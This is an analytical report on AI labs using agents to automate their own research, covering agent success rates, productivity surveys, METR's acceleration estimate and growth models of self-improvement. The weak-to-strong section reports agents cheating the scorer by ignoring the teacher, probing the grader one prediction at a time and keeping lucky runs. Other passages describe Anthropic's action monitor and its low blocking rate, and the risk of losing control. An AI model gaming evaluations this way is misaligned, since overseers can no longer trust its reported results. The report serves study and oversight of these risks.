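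By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The pace of model improvement has changed far less than agent use. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with about 14 for the whole field on Epoch's own index. The two indices use different benchmarks, so this small difference may mean little.

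Spending gives a similar picture. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, points out that the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June and July. He guesses that the median jumped when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In October it was $2,400, which would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower. The researchers also don't pay for the computing themselves, so they could use a lot of it even if it weren't worth the price.

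OpenAI came closer to measuring the agents' value when it asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that agents make each remaining person about 1 / 0.6, or 1.7, times as productive. This gain is large, but much smaller than one would infer from the ratio of agent time to human time. The estimate also relies on guesses about a hypothetical trade by people who use the agents every day.

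Success rates are the most direct test of the intern claim. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at real tasks, and leaves out those with an unclear outcome. The overall rates in October, 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour ones, hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
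| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement in these rates since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rates may also be too high, because some failures are hard to spot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

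In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figure does not distinguish a one-line hint from a major correction. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, but these interventions show that researchers could not rely on the system to finish a day's work unaided.

OpenAI has a fair case that it has built a research intern by its own loose definition. Its headline figures stop at eight-hour tasks, where agents fail more often than they succeed, so they don't establish the most demanding part of the definition, which is doing tasks that take a few days. METR's time horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, provides some outside support for that part, though much of OpenAI's research is messier and harder to check than METR's tasks.

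### From intern to researcher

A research intern can let someone else choose the problem. OpenAI sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens, into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Counting tokens somewhat exaggerates the gap between planning and the other phases, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than the code for an experiment. Planning would therefore look small even if researchers often delegated it.

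Interviews with researchers give better evidence. OpenAI asked staff where the core ideas behind its recent models came from. They attributed all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

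Staff also told OpenAI that agents produce sloppy work that needs close checking and lack "research taste", the judgment of which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. One pretraining researcher claimed to have better judgment than the agents but had no confidence that this would last. These interviews cover only two model releases and depend on people's memory of who thought of what. Still, the change between September and November is in the area that matters most for the 2028 target.

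OpenAI also tracks this progress through its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI asked 28 researchers to make a similar comparison, and 27 preferred its newest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI's tests included finding out why real experiments had failed, writing faster code for its own chips and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. In thezvi's view, the tests alone don't give a great picture but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

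The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold speed-up in developing new generations of models. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of improvement and that it certifies itself, since no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 in this category. The essay proposes instead that OpenAI halt once METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months, or about 330 working hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach that threshold around the end of 2027, shortly before OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher.

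### Accelerating the economy and a personal AGI

The June plan has two other goals, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki present them as part of a third phase for OpenAI, after research and building products, that aims to make advanced AI abundant, cheap and easy enough for everyone to use. Neither goal has a date or a measure of success, and Pachocki calls the automated researcher by far the most urgent of the three goals. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives this low priority because RSI and automated work on alignment are more pressing.

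The plan promises faster science, higher productivity and higher economic growth, with everyone sharing in the gains. As practical steps, OpenAI offers 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models, and its subsidiary DeployCo sends engineers into companies to build AI into their work. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company has 2.5 million business customers. As an example of progress in science, Friar cites an internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. The promise to share the gains is the vaguest part, since the plan doesn't explain who would distribute them or how.

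The personal AGI is an assistant that would help people at work and in everyday life. In October 2025 Altman described reaching it through ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and future devices. OpenAI's products already reach more than a billion people a week, about one in eight worldwide, so distribution is the most concrete part of this goal. In 2025 Altman had no plans for an advertising-based business model, but by September 2026 advertising was helping to pay for free access.

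OpenAI has not specified what an assistant must be able to do to count as a personal AGI. An assistant that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could do most of its owner's job, which is hard to reconcile with the June plan's rejection of automating everything. Altman and Pachocki answer that people will decide what is worth doing, which gives people a role but does not explain how they would earn a living from it.

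Cost is another obstacle. If a billion people each used $600 of computing a day at list prices, as the median OpenAI researcher did in August, the bill would be $600 billion a day, more than the world economy produces in a day. Most people would need far less than an AI researcher, and prices are falling quickly. If the cost of a given amount of AI work fell by three-quarters every year, $600 of use would cost about 59 cents after five years.

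### The computing power behind the plan

All three goals depend on far more computing power. Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure with a capacity of roughly 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. Its partners include Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, AMD, Broadcom, Google and SoftBank. In the long run, Altman wanted to add a gigawatt every week at a cost of about $20 billion each. Building at that rate and price would cost just over $1 trillion a year. Altman acknowledged that the company would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to sustain its plans.

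The automated researcher adds to this demand because its agents and the experiments they start both use computing power. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may account for only part of the increase. The company expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.

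OpenAI is therefore also trying to use power more efficiently. Its first custom chip for running models, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems it was tested against, according to Friar, who planned to begin deploying it by the end of 2026. Friar also says that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped improve the software that serves models to customers, and that the improvements cut serving costs by 20%. Agents complete code for such systems without help less often than any other kind of work, so even an assistant that usually needs supervision can save a company of OpenAI's size a great deal of money.

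## Anthropic's use of Claude to build its successors

Anthropic is also handing more and more of its AI research to its own models. The company describes this most fully in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark. Unlike OpenAI's plan, the essay sets no target date. Its timeline labels the stage at which Claude builds and trains new versions of itself "20XX?". Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

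Much of the essay is Anthropic's internal evidence about how far Claude has taken over each kind of work. The company chose which results to publish. It also published caveats, several in footnotes, and some change what the best-known numbers mean.

### Tasks, methods and goals

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. New employees carry out tasks that someone else specifies. More experienced employees receive a goal and work out the method themselves, and the most senior choose the goals.

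| What the worker decides | Example | Anthropic's view of Claude in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only how to carry out a set task | Fix an export button that doesn't work | Matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment |
| The method | Find out why a network slows down under heavy load | Can work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem |
| The goal | Decide what the team should build next quarter | Large gaps remain |

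Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divide work with it in a similar way. Anthropic used a classifier to sort the decisions in each session and found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. Planning decisions include the choice of approach as well as the goal, so users still seem to supply a good part of the method.

The evidence is strongest for assigned tasks. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with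 Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. OpenAI asked its own staff about a trade-off, and their answers implied a gain of about 1.7 times, so such estimates probably depend a lot on the question asked.

Claude has also improved on problems where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. A Claude model judges each coding session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours.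 Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two or three days.

Comparing Anthropic's 76% with OpenAI's 35% for tasks of four to eight hours doesn't show whose agents are better, because OpenAI groups tasks by length and Anthropic groups them by how open-ended they are.

The quality of Claude's code is harder to judge than its success at tasks. Many Anthropic staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change first. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

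### Two tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

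Those multiples depend heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training. Good engineers have already worked for years on the code for a frontier model, so it has much less waste to remove. The human figure also covers less than a day's work, and someone with a few weeks would presumably get further. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code.

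The other test comes closer to measuring judgment. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open question, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

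This doesn't show that Claude had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the person had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held in general, Claude would do better than the researchers overall only if they went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. The judge was also a Claude model, and might favour the kind of step that Claude models tend to suggest. The test does give a rough measure of progress between models, but with 129 moments its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

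### A research project run by agents

In its most ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave Claude a whole research problem, weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems come to know more than people do, people will have to supervise models whose answers they can't fully check. Researchers study a small version of this situation by having a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The problem is to train the stronger model so that it doesn't just copy the weak model's mistakes.

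Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the student's accuracy after training on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as it would be after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers. A PGR of 0.23 would then mean the student reached 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

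The teacher was an open-weight Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models picked the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace and the researchers' code for the earlier methods. The agents shared findings on a forum and could send predictions to a server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

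The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. The result shows that a fairly small budget can produce a lot of progress on a problem like this one, but it doesn't establish that Claude is the better researcher hour for hour.

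Some of the winning methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another scored 0.78 by estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, based partly on the student's own tendencies, and correcting the labels before training. The agents succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

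People chose the problem, built the tests and decided how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different starting point, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving the agents a fixed workflow hurt their results badly. Without one, they would run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

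The methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the production trial didn't test the best method. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the larger model's opinions was too crude.

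The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed a single prediction and checked whether their score went up to learn the correct answer for that example. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the tests, but the agents found new tricks. The agents could also score their work as often as they liked and keep whichever training runs happened to come out well, which could have inflated the 0.97. The high score on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, because the agents hadn't used that task to develop it.

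Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste. Checking results would then limit progress more than coming up with ideas would. But this approach requires a reliable score. Anthropic chose the problem because it has one, and most alignment problems don't. In a follow-up project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Those benchmarks also provide scores, but a model can improve on a deception benchmark without becoming more honest in general.

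### The three futures

One objection to this evidence is that Claude is worst at choosing the right problems, which matters most. Anthropic replies first that AI research seldom depends on flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at this. Each person could therefore direct far more research, even if Claude never got better at choosing problems. Second, Anthropic argues that models may yet learn to choose problems well, just as they learned to explain jokes.

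The first reply has better support, since people at Anthropic already direct more work than they used to. But experiments still use computing power, and people's choice of experiments matters more as Claude becomes able to run more of them. Anthropic supports the second reply mainly with the next-step test, in which the models usually did worse than people who were doing well.

Anthropic describes three possible futures:

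1. **The trend stalls.** Bigger models bring smaller gains, or chips and electricity run short. Existing models would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.
2. **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people set the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
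3. **AI systems build their successors.** Computing power and the discovery of better algorithms set the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify the work.

Anthropic expects the second future and considers the first unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. METR's November measurements fit that view. They bear out the essay's suggestion that models might manage tasks of several days within the year, and the time horizon is doubling in slightly less than the four months the essay gave. In the second future, the slowest human step would still limit progress, and Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck.

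Anthropic is least certain about alignment in the third future. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. Small faults might instead build up as each model trained the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control. Anthropic says it might not be able to build tools to tell which was happening. It also says slowing down would probably be good if developers could do so effectively, and it has offered to slow or pause under certain conditions.

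Clark's forecast sounds more like the third future. A month before the essay came out, he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The forecast and the essay are compatible if the second future is a stage on the way to the third, or if a model could carry out the whole training process while people still decided what kind of successor to train.

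### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it does its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes.

For the first of these, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so roughly two-thirds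 was at level 3. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which an AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution by itself.

"Leads" therefore means less here than in ordinary use. A person who leads a project usually has some say in its purpose, but Claude can "lead" a task that someone else chose. In the June essay's terms, leading mostly means supplying the method. The steep rise since February may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If many tasks were already close to the line between levels 3 and 4, a modest gain in reliability could move many of them across at once. Anthropic worked out the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and it can't always be easy to tell from these how closely someone was directing an agent. Also, 26% of the work could account for much more or less than 26% of the progress.

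People see little of this activity. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave, that the monitor misses misbehaviour, or both.

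Anthropic's employees could not read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August, counting only agents that employees work with interactively. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Many employees now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. The company is hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise, as one would expect if Claude were taking over junior roles.

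Safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the figures are cautious, because when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

### What Anthropic told investors

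Anthropic has also had to describe its business and the risks to it in an S-1, the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the US public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as presenting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the core business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic's position is much firmer than in the June essay, which treated RSI as a possibility that the world might want more time to prepare for.

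In an amended filing in November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see or expect improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

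UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports several warnings from the filing. Anthropic might develop models faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. It has not always noticed an acceleration immediately, and might miss one again. It has not found that any current model exceeds the self-improvement threshold, though it is still evaluating the data. Companies tend to list many risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the filing's "may imminently" is weaker than a forecast. But the admission about past acceleration is more specific than a standard warning.

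Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't currently expect Claude to be able to design and build frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering policy changes to keep people in control. Like OpenAI, it faces the difficulty of keeping people involved. With 30,000 agents at work and about 50 cases a week reaching a person, Anthropic will have to decide what counts as meaningful oversight.

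Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, and promised a report from Anthropic on where it stands against its own policy.

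## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic employees have reported that AI makes them as much as 12 times as productive. Both figures could be roughly right, because a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments and other people's decisions. For developers' plans, the most important question is whether each gain in speed helps produce the next one.

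### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment at length, including a summary of what the team could see: test scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

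The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to cut anything non-public, and because of its redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the main conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

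### How METR got to a factor of two

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores on such an index have tended to rise along a roughly straight line, so a steeper line means faster progress. METR compared the slopes before and after October 2025 and found that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

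The interval covers only statistical error. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR's overall judgment, which also takes the redacted evidence into account, is a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

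The estimate depends a good deal on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newest models make that argument much harder to defend, but they are few and recent.

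METR had not expected this result. Research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a clear acceleration would normally require a large increase in some other input. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

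### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, and the old slope already reflects that growth. Computing power could have made the line steeper only if it had begun to grow faster. METR saw the training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This does not by itself rule out a larger supply of computing power for experiments as the cause.

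80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* considers several other explanations for the acceleration, including a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Any of these may have started it, and METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But these explanations do not account well for why the acceleration has lasted. A single breakthrough, for example, would raise scores once, and progress should then return to its old rate.

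METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Under the 1.9 estimate, that would be about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw early signs that this was changing.

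The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, many of its benchmarks are nearly saturated, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

### Why employees' own estimates run so high

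The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express reports it as the average among staff using Anthropic's best internal model, while EconoTimes describes it as the high end of the answers. It is double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered with little thought, and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

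METR's doubts about such surveys come partly from its own randomised trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, the programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

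A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time:

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

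Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true saving was probably larger. Lower pay also discouraged people from joining, and participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

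These trials used tools that are now at least a year old, so they give little idea of how much today's agents help. They are still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster. Self-reports also depend on what people count. A researcher with an agent may build ten charts that nobody would have made by hand, and making those charts ten times faster does not speed up development of the next model by the same factor.

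Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition. A company is four times as productive with AI if it would be just as happy to give AI up and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models made the company four times as productive in this sense, although the median answer in Anthropic's March poll was about four. People who are asked directly about productivity aren't asked to consider that trade.

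### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate figure for one kind of work would exaggerate the effect on the whole. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 10 times.

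The law can reconcile the polls with METR's estimate. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. A company could therefore have some employees who are many times more productive and still move only about twice as fast. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the true share of work that AI speeds up, and progress on a benchmark is not the same as work completed.

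The limit also rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks. The greatest possible speed-up is 10-fold when 90% of the work is automated and 100-fold when 99% is. A company could therefore see modest gains for a long time and then much larger ones, even if AI took over tasks at a steady rate. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it does not account for how researchers can change the way they work, for example by running many simple tests instead of one carefully planned one.

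### When progress feeds on itself

A factor of two, however impressive, could be a one-time gain in speed. Progress would feed on itself only if better AI kept increasing the rate at which AI improves, despite the fact that good ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this contest with a simple growth model:

g = k × R^λ × S^(−β).

S is the efficiency of AI software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to extra research effort. It is usually assumed to be 1 or below, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

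Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Replacing R with S gives

g ∝ S^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, even with research fully automated. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If efficiency doubled six times while research input doubled five times, r would be about 1.2.

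Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, a small difference in β produces very different futures:

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten, a gain of about 1,000 times | just under 3 years | about 10 years |

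In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, because software must eventually approach some limit to its efficiency, and the model doesn't estimate that limit.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one year, but gave only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Their range for r is wide because nobody has a good record of how much research effort went into past algorithms, and r may fall as the easier improvements run out.

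Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of model to several fields in which advances in one help the others. For example, better AI can design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the simplest version with two loops, their values of r add. If software had an r of 0.8 and chip design had 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, with a combined r of 1.3. The chip loop would be much slower in practice, since new chips need factories.

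Some forecasts extend recent trends instead of using the growth model. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. This shows how quickly AI could take over the work, but the figures count tasks and don't measure r, which determines what happens after full automation.

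### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

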